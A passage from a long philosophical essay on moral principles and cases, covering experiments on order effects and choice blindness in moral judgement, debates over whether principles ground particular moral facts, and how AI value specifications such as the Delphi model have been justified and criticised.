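They repeated the experiment with a larger group in 2015, in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone read Switch and either Push or *Drop*, in which a lever drops the victim into the boxcar's path. The rating scale ran from 1 (extremely good) through 4 (neutral) to 7 (extremely bad).

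| Case | Average rating when read first | Average rating when read second |
|---|---|---|
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 |

The order of the cases mostly affected ratings of Switch, which people on average thought fairly good if they read it first and very slightly bad if they had just read one of the other cases. Respondents gave Push and Switch the same rating 24% of the time when Switch came first and 45% of the time when Push did. Because the order was random, the gap suggests that at least a fifth of respondents would have changed whether they rated the two cases the same if they had read them in the other order. Most of the rest may have been unaffected.

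Rehren and Blunden (2024), in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, call such order effects rather small. In the 2012 study, reading Push first moved the average rating of Switch by only half a point on the seven-point scale. The shift in 2015 was twice as large, but still far from the kind of change people undergo when they give up a belief in slavery. Rehren and Blunden also warn against generalising from trolley cases to the rest of morality.

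A shift isn't necessarily a mistake either. Judging Push first may help someone notice something about Switch they would have missed, such as that the one person on the side track has done nothing to deserve being killed. The philosophers Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar suggest that people see no morally relevant difference between the cases and therefore revise one verdict to match the other. If so, people in the experiment were seeking reflective equilibrium, though the verdicts they reached depended on which case they judged first. Rehren and Blunden reply that Campbell and Kumar offer no direct evidence for this explanation, and that there are several other possible explanations.

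Newer evidence from legal cases counts against it as a complete account. Troop and Lagnado (2025), in *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making*, ran five studies with 1,023 participants, nearly all of them laypeople. In one study, 199 people played a judge deciding whether to let a patient end his life in a hospital so that surgeons could use his organs to save two others. Of the 98 who first read about a patient with multiple sclerosis, 61 would have allowed it, compared with 21 of the 101 who first read about a patient with depression.

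Across the five studies, the order of the cases changed the verdict on only one case in each pair. Sometimes that verdict moved away from the one before it, which people trying to be consistent would have no reason to do. Perhaps the earlier case draws attention to facts that people would otherwise overlook in the later one, but Troop and Lagnado didn't get the same effect when they made those facts more prominent by other means. Nobody yet has a satisfactory explanation of why order affects some verdicts and not others.

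### Principles adopted afterwards

Philosophers often explain the difference between Push and Switch by the *doctrine of double effect*, which holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than to harm them as a foreseen side effect. At the end of the 2012 experiment, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked participants whether using one person's death as a means of saving several is better than, worse than or the same as causing it as a side effect. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel 2012) reports that 62% of the philosophers who had read Switch first endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who had read Push first. When the experimenters also varied the order of the moral luck cases, the figures were 70% and 28%. Among people with a doctorate in philosophy and a competence in ethics, the figures were 62% and 29%.

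This is more troubling than a changed verdict on Switch, because all the philosophers had read the same cases by the time they answered the question about the doctrine. None had information that the others lacked. The simplest interpretation, according to Schwitzgebel, is that philosophical skill in cases like these consists largely of choosing principles to rationalise verdicts that have other causes.

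But Schwitzgebel and Cushman did not find the same effect in 2015, when 59% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine after reading Switch first and 62% after reading Push or Drop first. The margin of error rules out an effect as large as the 16 points found in 2012, at least under the new conditions. Schwitzgebel and Cushman had left out the moral luck cases, added puzzles about risk and asked half the participants to reflect at length. Only 66 philosophers who didn't know the earlier research received a version close to the original, which is too few for a proper comparison. The claim that philosophers' principles depend on the order in which they read the cases therefore rests mainly on one experiment.

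The later study did find other signs that verdicts influence principles. Push and Drop both involve killing someone as a means, so the doctrine of double effect treats them alike. Among people without a philosophy degree, 60% of those who had read Push endorsed the doctrine, compared with 50% of those who had read Drop. Apparently the physical contact in Push made it seem much worse than Switch, and some people then explained the difference by a doctrine that has nothing to do with contact. Among philosophers, the figures were 63% and 57%, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

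Zachary Horne, Derek Powell and John Hummel reported in 2015 that a single counterexample lowered people's belief in a general moral principle. People should respond this way if cases can test principles, so the influence of cases on principles isn't in itself a fault. A counterexample is a reason to doubt a principle, but the order in which two cases are presented is not, and a person who has become less confident in a principle may not know which of these caused the change.

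### Arguing for the opposite view

In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) tested whether people recognise their own moral views when they see them. They gave 160 people in a park a two-page survey on a clipboard. About half rated their agreement with 12 general principles, such as whether an act that might harm the innocent can ever be permissible. The rest rated 12 statements about current controversies, such as whether the government should be allowed to monitor email to fight crime and terrorism.

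The clipboard was rigged. When participants turned over the first page, a slip of paper carrying some of the statements stuck to the back of the board and exposed a new set underneath. The experimenters then asked them to turn back, read three of their answers aloud and explain them. Two of the three statements now meant the opposite of the originals, but the participants' ratings beside them were unchanged.

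Participants corrected 44% of the reversed principles and 50% of the reversed statements about current issues, even counting cases where they said only afterwards that something had seemed wrong. 69% of participants accepted at least one reversal. Three raters who didn't know the original answers judged the recorded explanations and found that 53% of participants had argued unequivocally for the opposite of their own view at least once.

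The undetected reversals moved people's answers by an average of 4.4 points on a nine-point scale, and even at the extreme ends of the scale, people missed nearly a third of the reversals. People who said they had strong moral opinions were no better at noticing. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, report that researchers have found similar blindness to switched choices in a variety of domains.

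Participants who defended the opposite of their original view may have been responding reasonably. A mark in their own hand beside a statement is good evidence that they agreed with it, so it makes sense to look for the considerations that persuaded them. Many of these questions also have reasonable arguments on both sides. But the participants can't have reached their original view through the arguments they gave for its opposite. Being able to give good reasons for a verdict is therefore little evidence of where the verdict came from, which makes it harder to tell who meets Cohen's condition of clearly grasping why they hold their principles.

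Hall and colleagues had expected people to miss more reversed principles than reversed opinions on current issues, since abstract statements leave more room for exceptions, but they found no clear overall difference. The comparison is weaker evidence about verdicts on single cases, because most of the "issues" were policies or practices. Someone might miss a reversed opinion about surveillance but notice at once if a form recorded that Anna may keep her friend's book.

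### Can people screen out the unstable verdicts?

A defender of testing by cases can reply that only some verdicts are unstable, and that philosophers should leave those out. Rawls required considered judgements to be stable for much the same reason. *Order effects in moral judgment* (2012) argues from earlier research that order affects only verdicts on acts that people normally find acceptable, and only when an unacceptable act comes immediately before. This claim is too strong for the 2015 results, in which ratings of Push and Drop also moved a little, but the verdict on Switch was the least stable, so perhaps philosophers could keep Push and discard Switch.

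Screening by case would save some tests but not others. If it is wrong to push the man, then the principle that people should always save the most lives is false, whatever the verdict on Switch. But the verdict on Push fits a ban on all killing just as well as it fits the doctrine of double effect. The judgement that diverting the boxcar is acceptable favours the doctrine over the ban, but this is the judgement that shifts. Screening can therefore leave enough evidence to refute a simple principle while removing the evidence for a more refined one. It also takes a good deal of work, because researchers can't yet predict reliably which verdicts will move. Troop and Lagnado had no theoretical reason to expect one of their hospital cases to be less stable than the other.

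Another possibility is to select people whose judgements are more reliable. According to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021), philosophers who defend the use of intuitions objected that most early experiments had tested laypeople, whose mistakes don't show that trained philosophers make them too. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) point out that this defence works only if philosophers' intuitions differ from other people's and are better. People with more experience may well give different verdicts. *Tapped out or barely tapped?*, which compared participants in online research, found that 92% of inexperienced participants approved of diverting the trolley and 19% approved of pushing the man, against 74% and 26% in the standard sample. The comparison doesn't show which group judges better.

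In the 2015 study, 40% of the philosophers said they had a stable opinion about the trolley problem and the doctrine of double effect before the study, and 20% claimed expertise on them. Neither group was less affected by the order of the cases. Among professors specialising in ethics, 26% rated the pair of cases alike when Switch came first and 56% when it came second. That shift is larger than among the other philosophers, though the difference between the groups may be due to chance.

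Wording affected philosophers' choices too. Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked them to choose between saving a fixed number of people from a disaster and taking a gamble that would save either everyone or no one. The gamble was preferred by 79% when the options described how many people would die, compared with 32% when equivalent options described how many would be saved. According to Daily Nous, later studies have confirmed that order affects moral philosophers' verdicts.

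A little more thought didn't help either. Half the participants in the 2015 study were told to consider arguments on both sides and imagine variants of each case, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long as the others, with a median of 98 seconds on the first case, but order affected their answers just as much.

A minute and a half is little time for reflection. A philosopher who writes about these cases for years will compare them in every order and discuss them with people who disagree. Schwitzgebel and Cushman say they wouldn't expect Judith Jarvis Thomson, who wrote some of the best-known work on the trolley problem, to change her mind with the order of presentation. The experiments are consistent with there being such people, since they measure differences between groups, and many individuals may not have been affected. But a defence that relies on stable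 judges needs some way to identify them, and neither job titles nor their own reports have worked so far. It would be more convincing to give the same people the same cases months apart, in different orders, and count only the verdicts that stay the same.

Even those verdicts would need a further check. Push was the most stable of the three boxcar cases, but people rated it 0.8 points worse on average than Drop, which differs from it mainly in the absence of physical contact. Many of the participants Cushman and colleagues questioned had denied that contact matters morally. A verdict can therefore be stable partly because of a feature the judge would call morally irrelevant. Researchers may detect this by changing one feature of the case at a time and asking the judges whether they would defend the difference it makes, but not by simply repeating the question.

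## Whether principles explain particular moral facts or summarise them

Suppose the verdict that Anna ought to return the book passes every such check and is true. Philosophers still disagree about what makes it true. Enoch (2019), in *How Principles Ground*, defends the most common answer, which is that a fact about the case and a moral principle together make the verdict true. In his example, someone ought to send off a paper by a deadline because they promised to and because people ought to keep their promises.

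The picture seems to reconcile two ideas that Väyrynen's *Grounding and Normative Explanation* describes as familiar but apparently in conflict. One is that moral facts always depend on non-moral facts, such as the fact that an act causes pain, and the other is that non-moral facts alone never fully explain a moral fact. Both can be true if the promise explains a moral fact only together with a principle. *Moral Generalizations and Moral Explanatory Pluralism* takes it as given that a particular killing is wrong partly because a principle holds.

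Berker (2019), in *The Explanatory Ambitions of Moral Principles*, argues that the picture is false. He thinks it draws support from an ambiguity in the claim that moral principles are explanatory. A principle may *mention* an explanation, as "breaking a promise makes an act wrong" does. Or the truth of a principle may itself be *part of* the explanation of why an act is wrong. A newspaper can report that heavy rain flooded a street, but the report didn't help to flood it. Berker accepts that principles mention explanations and denies that they are part of them. (He means principles as standards of what is right, not as guides to decisions.)

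The explanations in question are cases of *grounding*, the non-causal relation that people express with "because" or "in virtue of". A ground can be full or partial. The fact that a ball is crimson fully grounds the fact that it is red, but only partly grounds the fact that it is red and round.

### Two versions of the principle of utility

Suppose that utilitarianism is true and that returning the book would produce more happiness than anything else Anna could do. Her act is then obligatory. Berker asks whether the principle of utility is part of what makes it obligatory, and he considers two versions of the principle:

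- *Because version:* necessarily, an act is obligatory if and only if, and fully because, it maximises happiness.
- *Correlation version:* necessarily, an act is obligatory if and only if it maximises happiness.

Take the because version, and suppose that the principle and the fact about happiness together fully ground Anna's obligation. Berker's argument then goes as follows:

1. Only truths can ground anything, so the principle is true and Anna's act does maximise happiness.
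2. If the principle is true, any act that maximises happiness is obligatory fully because it does so.
3. So the fact that Anna's act maximises happiness fully grounds her obligation by itself.
4. The principle is therefore redundant as a ground.

Berker doesn't object to redundant grounds in general. But defenders of the common picture say principles play a special role in explaining verdicts, and it is hard to see what that role could be if the explanation is complete without them.

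The correlation version avoids redundancy, since it leaves open what makes an act obligatory. But Berker thinks a correlation is the wrong kind of thing to explain a verdict, even if it holds necessarily. Suppose a ball is red and round. Necessarily, whatever is red and round is red. Nobody would cite these two truths to explain why the ball is red. In *An Application in Metaethics* (2021), a seminar handout, Berker adds that the correlation between obligation and happiness holds in both directions. If it could explain why Anna's act is obligatory, then, together with the fact that her act is obligatory, it could equally explain why the act maximises happiness. Anyone who finds the correlation explanatory is probably reading it as the claim that acts are obligatory because they maximise happiness.

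A defender of the common picture might add the principle to its own list of grounds, so that an act is obligatory both because it maximises happiness and because of this very principle. Berker doubts that there could be such a fact. Writing the principle out in full would require writing it out inside itself, then again inside that, without end. He compares the simplest fact of this kind to the sentence "This sentence is true", which can consistently be taken as true or as not true, with nothing to settle which it is.

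The principle might instead explain why maximising happiness makes Anna's act obligatory. Berker replies that generalisations don't ground their instances. For example, necessarily, if something is black, that makes it black or blue. But this general truth doesn't explain why a particular ball's being black makes that ball black or blue. If anything, he thinks, the instances explain the generalisation.

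*Moral laws and moral worth* still recommends the second role for principles to *non-naturalists*, who think that some moral facts do not rest on natural facts. The recommendation depends on a claim about motives. Suppose Anna returns her book because her friend needs it, and Carla returns hers only because it is the right thing to do. Many people think Anna's act has more moral worth. This intuition is harder to accommodate if principles are themselves among the things that make acts right than if they explain why other things make acts right. Non-naturalists therefore have a reason to prefer the second role to the first, but this does not answer Berker's objection that generalisations can't perform either.

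### A summary of explanations

Berker keeps the "because" version of the principle but denies that it helps to make anything obligatory. On his view, explanation starts with particular acts. One act is obligatory because it maximises happiness, and so is another. If the same holds for every possible act, the principle of utility is true, and it summarises these explanations.

Berker's view of moral principles resembles David Lewis's "Humean" view of the laws of nature, named after David Hume. On Lewis's view, the law of gravity is part of the best summary of everything that happens, and does not make balls fall. But Berker's principles summarise which facts *make* acts right or wrong, rather than just which events go together. He needs these particular explanations to be real, and not just patterns that people notice afterwards.

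Berker is also more cautious than the word "summary" suggests, since he takes no stand on what, if anything, grounds a true principle. He says only that his view leaves room for one possible account, on which the principle's instances ground it. He is not defending particularism either, since he does not deny that there are short moral principles without exceptions. Ross could accept Berker's argument without changing his list of prima facie duties. *Moral Principles as Generics* (2023) departs further from tradition. It compares moral principles with "Tigers are striped", which is true although some tigers aren't, and concludes that principles are not suited to determining whether a particular act is right.

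Berker suggests how non-naturalists might accept his view. If some moral or other normative facts rest on nothing else, the principles are the obvious candidates, but there may be others. Perhaps nothing explains why how agony feels is a reason to avoid it. Or perhaps certain natural facts alone make acts wrong, and nothing explains why they do.

### Two relations called "because"

Enoch resists the inference from the principle's content to its redundancy. He distinguishes *normative* grounding from *metaphysical* grounding. Anna's promise alone is the full normative ground of her obligation, and normative grounding is the relation that the principle about promises mentions. But the full metaphysical ground consists of the promise and the principle together, so the principle is not redundant.

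In law, for comparison, a motorist who asks why she owes a fine may be told that she parked on a double yellow line. As far as traffic law is concerned, that is the whole reason. But a full account of what makes her owe the money would also mention that the relevant law is in force.

This reply requires Enoch to explain how the two relations are connected. Berker gives biological descent and academic descent, which runs through a line of doctoral supervisors, as an example of two unconnected relations. If normative and metaphysical grounding were equally unconnected, it would be a mystery why a principle about one should help to produce an instance of the other. Enoch could instead define normative grounding as metaphysical grounding with the principle left unmentioned. But the principle about promises would then mean that a promise, together with some principle linking promises to obligation,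 creates an obligation. The only candidate for this linking principle is the principle about promises itself, which brings back the circularity.

Enoch tries to connect metaphysical and moral grounding without defining either in terms of the other. In the passage that Berker's handout quotes, Enoch holds that the link "lies in the nature of the moral grounding relation". On his view, whenever a principle and some natural facts together metaphysically ground a moral fact, those natural facts alone fully ground it morally.

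Berker objects that it is mysterious why two separate relations should match so neatly, and that saying the match is in the nature of one of them doesn't remove the mystery. He also objects that the link explains the wrong thing. It shows what follows *if* the promise and the principle metaphysically ground Anna's obligation, but the puzzle was how they could ground it. This second objection is hard to answer, because anyone can derive the same conditional without Enoch's claim about natures. If the principle is one of the grounds, it is true, and if it is true, the promise alone is a full normative ground.

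Enoch also argues that the distinction helps separate the ethical question of whether people's reasons depend on their desires from the metaphysical question of what reasons ultimately consist in. Berker answers that Enoch's link would make each position on the first question imply a matching position on the second. People may not need two grounding relations to keep ethics apart from questions about its foundations anyway. In *Does the Unity of Grounding Matter?*, Akhlaghi accepts for the sake of argument that there is only one. A utilitarian's claim about what makes acts right is then "metaphysical", but only in the sense that it concerns how things are morally and not, for example, what words mean or what people can know. Akhlaghi thinks everyone who draws the usual distinction between ethics and its foundations can accept that. If he is right, Enoch has one less independent reason for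 positing two relations.

### Principles as laws

Fogal and Risberg (2020), in *The Metaphysics of Moral Explanations*, question what "fully" means in the because version. They divide a moral explanation into a particular natural fact, a general principle, and the moral fact to be explained. Causal explanations have the same structure. When a dropped ball falls, the law of gravity is part of the explanation but isn't one of the causes, so a complete list of the causes would leave out the law that connects them with the fall.

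So "Anna's act is obligatory fully because it maximises happiness" could mean that no other *particular* fact is needed, in which case the principle can be true and still be needed as the connection. Or it could mean that nothing is needed besides the fact about happiness, not even a connection. Fogal and Risberg deny that the principle of utility implies this. Step 3 of Berker's argument is therefore true only in a sense that doesn't make the principle redundant.

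They also have to say what a principle is, if it is neither a correlation nor a summary. They borrow a symbol that Martin Glazier introduced in 2016 for laws of metaphysics, and write the principle of utility as

*x* maximises happiness ≪<sub>*x*</sub> *x* is obligatory

The symbol ≪ stands for a general explanatory connection from what is on its left to what is on its right, and the small *x* shows that the connection holds for any act. Its instances do not make it true, and it would hold even if no act ever maximised happiness.

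A drawback of this proposal is that it needs a new basic notion that nobody can define. Berker had already objected that English has no way to express this notion, which would be surprising if it stood for something fundamental. Fogal and Risberg borrow Rudolf Carnap's comparison of ordinary language to a pocket knife, and reply that people make special tools when it is too crude for a job. Their reply seems right, since physicists have needed terms that did not exist in 1600.

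Berker's other objection is more serious. He asks when a statement of the form "It is a moral law that acts of this kind are wrong" is true. If moral laws help make acts wrong, the answer must be that an act's being of this kind, *together with this very law*, makes it wrong. The circularity is then built into moral laws themselves. Fogal and Risberg reply that this paraphrase is only approximate, and that nobody should expect to restate a basic notion accurately in other terms. Every theory has some basic notions, so they are entitled to one. But people who don't already believe in such laws will learn little from the symbol about how a law connects a promise with an obligation.

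Haderlie and Litland (2024), in *Grounding Legalism*, picture each grounding law as a mechanism that takes in some propositions and produces another. The law for "or", for example, takes in "it is raining" and produces "it is raining or snowing". They compare laws to rules of inference, citing Lewis Carroll's dialogue between Achilles and the tortoise. On their view, a law connects the grounds with what they ground and is not an additional ground. They think moral laws work the same way and that this answers Berker. They also define normative and metaphysical grounding in terms of a single more general notion, so they avoid Enoch's problem of linking two unrelated relations. But they too take the notion of a grounding law as basic, and they admit that they don't know how to define the "generative" relations to which such laws belong.

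Another option, which Fogal and Risberg call *moral platonism*, needs no special symbol. On this view, "lying is wrong" is about lying as a kind of act, just as "the Model T is famous" can be about a kind of car. A particular lie is wrong because it belongs to a kind that is wrong. As evidence that "wrong" has two related senses, Fogal and Risberg observe that it sounds slightly like a pun to say that Martin Luther King's assassination was wrong and so is lying.

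Platonism avoids Berker's choice between principles that contain a "because" and principles that state only a correlation, since it takes a principle to attribute wrongness to a kind of act. But when people call a species of dinosaur fifty feet tall, they mean that its adult members were about that tall. Platonists have to deny that the wrongness of lying depends on individual lies in this way. They must also explain why lying on a Tuesday, presumably also a wrong kind of act, doesn't help explain why Tuesday's lies are wrong. Fogal and Risberg concede that it is hard to distinguish the kinds that explain from those that don't, though they think the difficulty isn't peculiar to morality.

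Gideon Rosen faced a similar problem when he tried to defend a version of the correlation view. He proposed that only some necessary correlations are moral laws, and that the nature of wrongness fixes a list of features that *could* make acts wrong. Berker's handout offers a counterexample. Suppose all killing is wrong, and Gertrude kills Hugo when she doesn't need to kill him to save her own life. Some people believe that killing is wrong only when it isn't needed for self-preservation, so both "killing" and "killing that isn't needed for self-preservation" seem to belong on the list. On Rosen's proposal, each feature makes Gertrude's act wrong, even though those people are, by supposition, mistaken.

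### Why a second act must be like the first

Fogal and Risberg think that principles have to do explanatory work because of supervenience, the claim that moral differences require natural ones. They state it as

(∀*F* in *M*)(∀*x*)[*Fx* → (∃*G* in *N*)(*Gx* & □(∀*y*)(*Gy* → *Fy*))]

Here *M* is the set of moral properties, *N* is the set of natural properties, and □ means "necessarily". Anything with a moral property *F* has some natural property *G*, possibly a very complicated one, such that necessarily everything with *G* has *F*.

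Their example is a good man called Matti. On Berker's view, certain natural facts about Matti fully explain why he is good. If full grounds guarantee what they ground, Matti could not have been like that without being good. But it doesn't follow that Folke, who is like Matti in every natural respect, is good too, because Berker's explanation connects facts about Matti only with other facts about Matti. If the same connection happens to hold for Folke and every other possible person, that looks like "a kind of modal miracle". If a principle helps explain why Matti is good, the same principle applies to Folke.

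This matters for testing principles against cases, because using a verdict on Anna as evidence about Ben assumes that whatever makes her act obligatory would do the same for his. Berker could adopt Rosen's principle of *Formality*, which requires grounding to work the same way everywhere, so that if being crimson makes one ball red, it makes every crimson ball red. Fogal and Risberg object that Berker cannot explain why Formality is true. He could answer that the assumption isn't special to morality, and that there is nothing surprising about all crimson balls being red.

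Fogal and Risberg also leave something unexplained. They can explain why Matti and Folke are alike only if the basic moral principles hold necessarily, and they admit that non-naturalists must accept some of these necessary connections as brute facts. Their explanation of supervenience is an advantage over Berker's view only if it is better to leave moral laws unexplained than to leave Formality unexplained. Berker's assumption is more economical, because it covers balls as well as people. But Fogal and Risberg at least identify something that Matti's case and Folke's have in common besides the natural facts. Non-naturalists may face a further problem. Van Doorn argues in *A Tension in Some Non-Naturalistic Explanations of Moral Truths* that the grounding role they give to moral laws is inconsistent with other constraints on what those laws can be like.

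### Does Cohen need principles to explain?

Berker lists Cohen's chapter *The Facts* among the works that assume that principles partly ground particular moral facts, or something similar. He doesn't discuss how much of Cohen's argument depends on this assumption. What follows applies Berker's reasoning to Cohen's second premise, that a more ultimate principle explains why a fact supports a principle. Neither philosopher drew this inference.

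In Cohen's example, a more ultimate principle, that people should help others to pursue their projects, explains a principle about promises. Berker's argument is instead about verdicts on particular acts. *Varieties of Normative Explanation* warns that explanations of principles and explanations of particular verdicts may not work in the same way.

The redundancy argument does not apply to this example. It applies to the principle of utility because that principle implies that a single fact fully makes an act obligatory. The principle about projects, with a "because" added, implies that an act is one that people should do because it helps with someone's project. This leaves open what makes the *principle about promises* true. The fact that projects depend on promises may well make it true only in combination with the principle about projects, so Cohen can still claim that the principle about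 projects explains something.

But the argument does apply to the additions that Kofman considered empty. Suppose Anna says that if people's projects depend on promises, then that fact fully makes it the case that people should keep their promises. If she is right, the fact is sufficient without her conditional. If she drops the words "fully makes it the case", her conditional states only a correlation. Berker's dilemma therefore gives Kofman a further reason to say that such conditionals explain nothing.

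A remark in Berker's handout about how general truths are related raises a more serious problem for Cohen. Berker denies that "everyone in this room is under seven feet tall" grounds "everyone in this room who was born after 1990 is under seven feet tall". The older people's heights help make the wider statement true but are irrelevant to the narrower one. If moral principles work the same way, the principle about projects is true partly because of acts that involve no promises, such as moving a car so that a neighbour can get to work, and those acts have nothing to do with why people should keep promises. The wider principle would then include the narrower one without explaining it, and Cohen's second premise would be false.

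Cohen could reply that people often explain a narrow generalisation by a wider one. Physicists use Newton's law of gravity, which also covers falling apples, to explain why planets move in ellipses. Someone who regards laws of nature as summaries can still accept this as an explanation. The objection also assumes that a principle's instances make it true, which Berker leaves open and Fogal and Risberg reject.

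If the instances do make a principle true, however, that also affects what Cohen means by a principle that rests on no facts. He tests for this by asking whether a person could go on holding the principle while denying the facts. "It is raining or it is not raining" passes that test because it is true whatever the weather, but when it rains, the rain makes it true. Fogal and Risberg contrast truths of this kind with "seven is prime", which does not depend on how things turn out, and they think the basic moral principles are like the truth about seven. Cohen needs them to be right if he wants his conclusion to cover moral truth as well as people's reasons for their principles. His test shows only that a principle would survive a change in the facts, and a principle that summarises particular cases in every possible world would survive it too.

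## Justifying value specifications for AI systems

A company that trains a chatbot has to decide how it should respond when, for example, a user wants help telling a lie. The company can collect people's verdicts on many such cases and train the chatbot to reproduce them, or it can write down principles and train the chatbot to follow them. Either way, it produces a *value specification*, a statement or a body of examples meant to determine what an AI system should value or how it should behave. Researchers who have tried to justify such specifications have drawn on the debate about principles and cases, and especially on Rawls.

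### A textbook of verdicts

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, started from verdicts and trained a language model called Delphi to predict how people in the United States would judge everyday situations. When a user enters "killing a bear", Delphi returns "it's wrong". Adding "to save a child" changes the output to "it's okay", but adding "to please a child" does not.

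Jiang and colleagues started from cases for two reasons. First, AI systems apply abstract rules badly when the rules conflict, as "it is wrong to lie" and "it is wrong to hurt your loved ones" do when the truth would hurt a partner's feelings. Second, researchers who write principles put their own values into them, and using a large collection of other people's verdicts leaves less room for that. Jiang and colleagues admit that they still had to make some value-laden choices.

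The Commonsense Norm Bank contains 1.7 million judgements by crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. About 1.5 million of these come from a single earlier dataset. The crowdworkers were mostly educated, white Americans.

Jiang and colleagues present Delphi as a large-scale version of a procedure that Rawls proposed in 1951 but lacked the technology to carry out. But Delphi lacks most of that procedure's safeguards. Rawls counted only verdicts that competent judges reached after investigating a real dispute and hearing the people involved. A crowdworker who judges "ignoring a phone call" has no facts to investigate and nobody to hear from. Rawls also wanted the verdicts to lead to principles that people could consciously apply and discuss. Delphi stores its patterns in 11 billion numerical parameters that nobody can read as principles, so it gives competent judges no principles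 to accept or reject.

Delphi predicts the crowdworkers' verdicts impressively well. On cases kept out of its training data, its output matched their judgements 92.8% of the time. GPT-3 and GPT-4, two general-purpose models from OpenAI, scored 60.2% and 79.5% without being given examples. The researchers also wrote 259 situations to test how Delphi handled added details. Its verdicts always shifted in the same direction as people's judgements, and in 74.5% of cases the size of the shift matched too. These figures measure how well Delphi predicts people's judgements, but they aren't evidence that those judgements are right.

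The Allen Institute for AI put Delphi online in October 2021. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, visitors easily obtained racist, sexist or pro-genocidal verdicts. Delphi said that spending $15 billion on Christmas presents for one's own children was wasteful, but spending $15 million was okay. The institute added a disclaimer within days.

To measure such biases, Jiang and colleagues combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social groups to make 8,094 sentences, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi disagreed with 6.07% of the sentences about groups defined by wealth or class, its highest rate for any type of group. The researchers then asked crowdworkers to correct its answers to about 78,000 questions from the public website, many of them about race or gender, and trained an improved model, Delphi+. They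 also tried wording the sentences with "should have" instead of "have". The table shows how often each model disagreed with the sentences.

| Wording | Delphi | Delphi+ |
|---|---|---|
| "have the right to" | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| "should have the right to" | 0.2% | 0.1% |

The first wording is ambiguous, because a sentence about what rights people have can describe how a society treats them. Some of Delphi's errors may therefore reflect the denial of these rights in many societies, and the much lower figures in the second row fit that explanation. More importantly, the researchers counted these verdicts as errors because they assumed that every group has every right in the Declaration, a principle they did not get from the Norm Bank. If the crowdworkers' verdicts were the only standard, a verdict that reproduced a common prejudice would count as correct.

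In another experiment they combined Delphi with ten moral rules, such as "do not kill", from the philosopher Bernard Gert. Given the phrase "mass genocide for greater good", this hybrid system breaks it into parts, produces paraphrases, and collects verdicts on all of them from Delphi and the rules. Because some verdicts contradict each other, the system looks for the most consistent combination, sets aside those that do not fit, and returns a negative answer. The hybrid system was 3.7% more accurate than Delphi on extreme cases from the public website and 2% less accurate on the Norm Bank.

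Jiang and colleagues see such hybrids as first steps towards reflective equilibrium, which Delphi alone does not achieve. In a hybrid, a rule can overrule a learned verdict, and a learned verdict can overrule the application of a rule. But a person seeking reflective equilibrium can also rewrite a rule that keeps giving bad results, which the hybrid cannot do.

### Predicting a verdict and giving one

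Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) had criticised an earlier version of Delphi in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, partly for its data. Delphi's output for "drinking soy milk if I'm allergic to soy" was "it's bad", although doing so is imprudent rather than immoral. It returned "you shouldn't" for drinking coffee both if you're Mormon and if you're pregnant, which mixes a religious rule with medical advice. Several of the datasets behind the Norm Bank also rely heavily on a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they have behaved badly. Nobody knows how to choose a representative sample of all the situations that call for moral judgement, and these datasets are unlikely to provide one.

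Jiang and colleagues say that Delphi only describes what people judge. Talat and colleagues' main objection is that a system that outputs moral judgements is normative whatever its designers intend, because to call an act wrong is to say that people ought not to do it. This objection would apply even to a system with perfect data.

This claim does not hold for every possible system. A pollster can report that nine in ten Americans condemn something without condemning it. If Delphi returned "most of our crowdworkers would call this wrong", it too would only be reporting opinion. But it returns "it's wrong", and its designers use it for more than reporting opinion. In the 2025 article they use Delphi to pick the most morally positive sentences for a program that writes stories, and they mention that it has guided software agents away from harmful actions in text-based games. In these uses the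 crowd's verdict serves as the standard of good behaviour.

Talat and colleagues recall a contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox, and the average guess came very close to the truth. They think it is a mistake to average moral judgements in the same way, because nobody can check the answer to a moral question by measurement. A realist would reply that the question may still have a correct answer. Even so, averaging, like consensus, does not correct a prejudice that most people share. Talat and colleagues give the example of hostility to Roma, which is a majority view in parts of Europe.

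Talat and colleagues also argue that moral views improve because people can contest them, as they did with slavery. Delphi gives no reasons for people to dispute, and it is unclear who is accountable for its verdicts. The crowdworkers don't know how the system has recombined their judgements, and the researchers can say that they didn't make those judgements. Talat and colleagues would prefer to make AI systems safe the way seat belts make cars safer, without giving them any view of ethics. This approach is attractive for many tools but less helpful for a chatbot, because its developers have to decide how it should respond to a request for help with a lie, and refusing expresses a view as much as answering does.

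### From what people judge to what is right

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, argue that no collection of verdicts could justify a principle. They begin by separating two things that people call values. One is what people happen to prefer, and the other is ethical principles that someone can reasonably defend. Their argument then runs as follows:

1. Data about what people do or judge are descriptive. "Many people find deception unethical" reports a fact about people, even though their opinion is a moral one.
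2. No valid argument leads from purely descriptive premises to a normative conclusion, such as that deception is wrong.
3. So anyone who trains a system on the data and claims that its behaviour is ethical needs a normative premise as well, for example that machines ought to have our values no matter what.
4. That premise needs a justification of its own, and more data about what people judge cannot supply it.

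Kim and colleagues add that developers need principles before they can choose the data. One of their examples is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. Some users sent it racist and misogynistic messages, Tay produced similar ones, and Microsoft shut it down. Developers who want to filter out such material must already have a view about what is wrong with it, so extracting their principles from the filtered data would be circular. Kim and colleagues argue that training on the opinions of professional ethicists would not help, citing Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiments as evidence that experts' verdicts are unreliable too.

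The argument shows that verdicts do not *entail* principles, but evidence rarely entails what it supports. If good judges of deception condemn it, that is evidence that it is wrong. Kim and colleagues could reply that calling them "good judges" already assumes the missing premise, since nobody can tell who judges well without some idea of which verdicts are right. Even Rawls's definition of competent judges, which leaves out their verdicts, assumes that everyone's interests deserve equal care.

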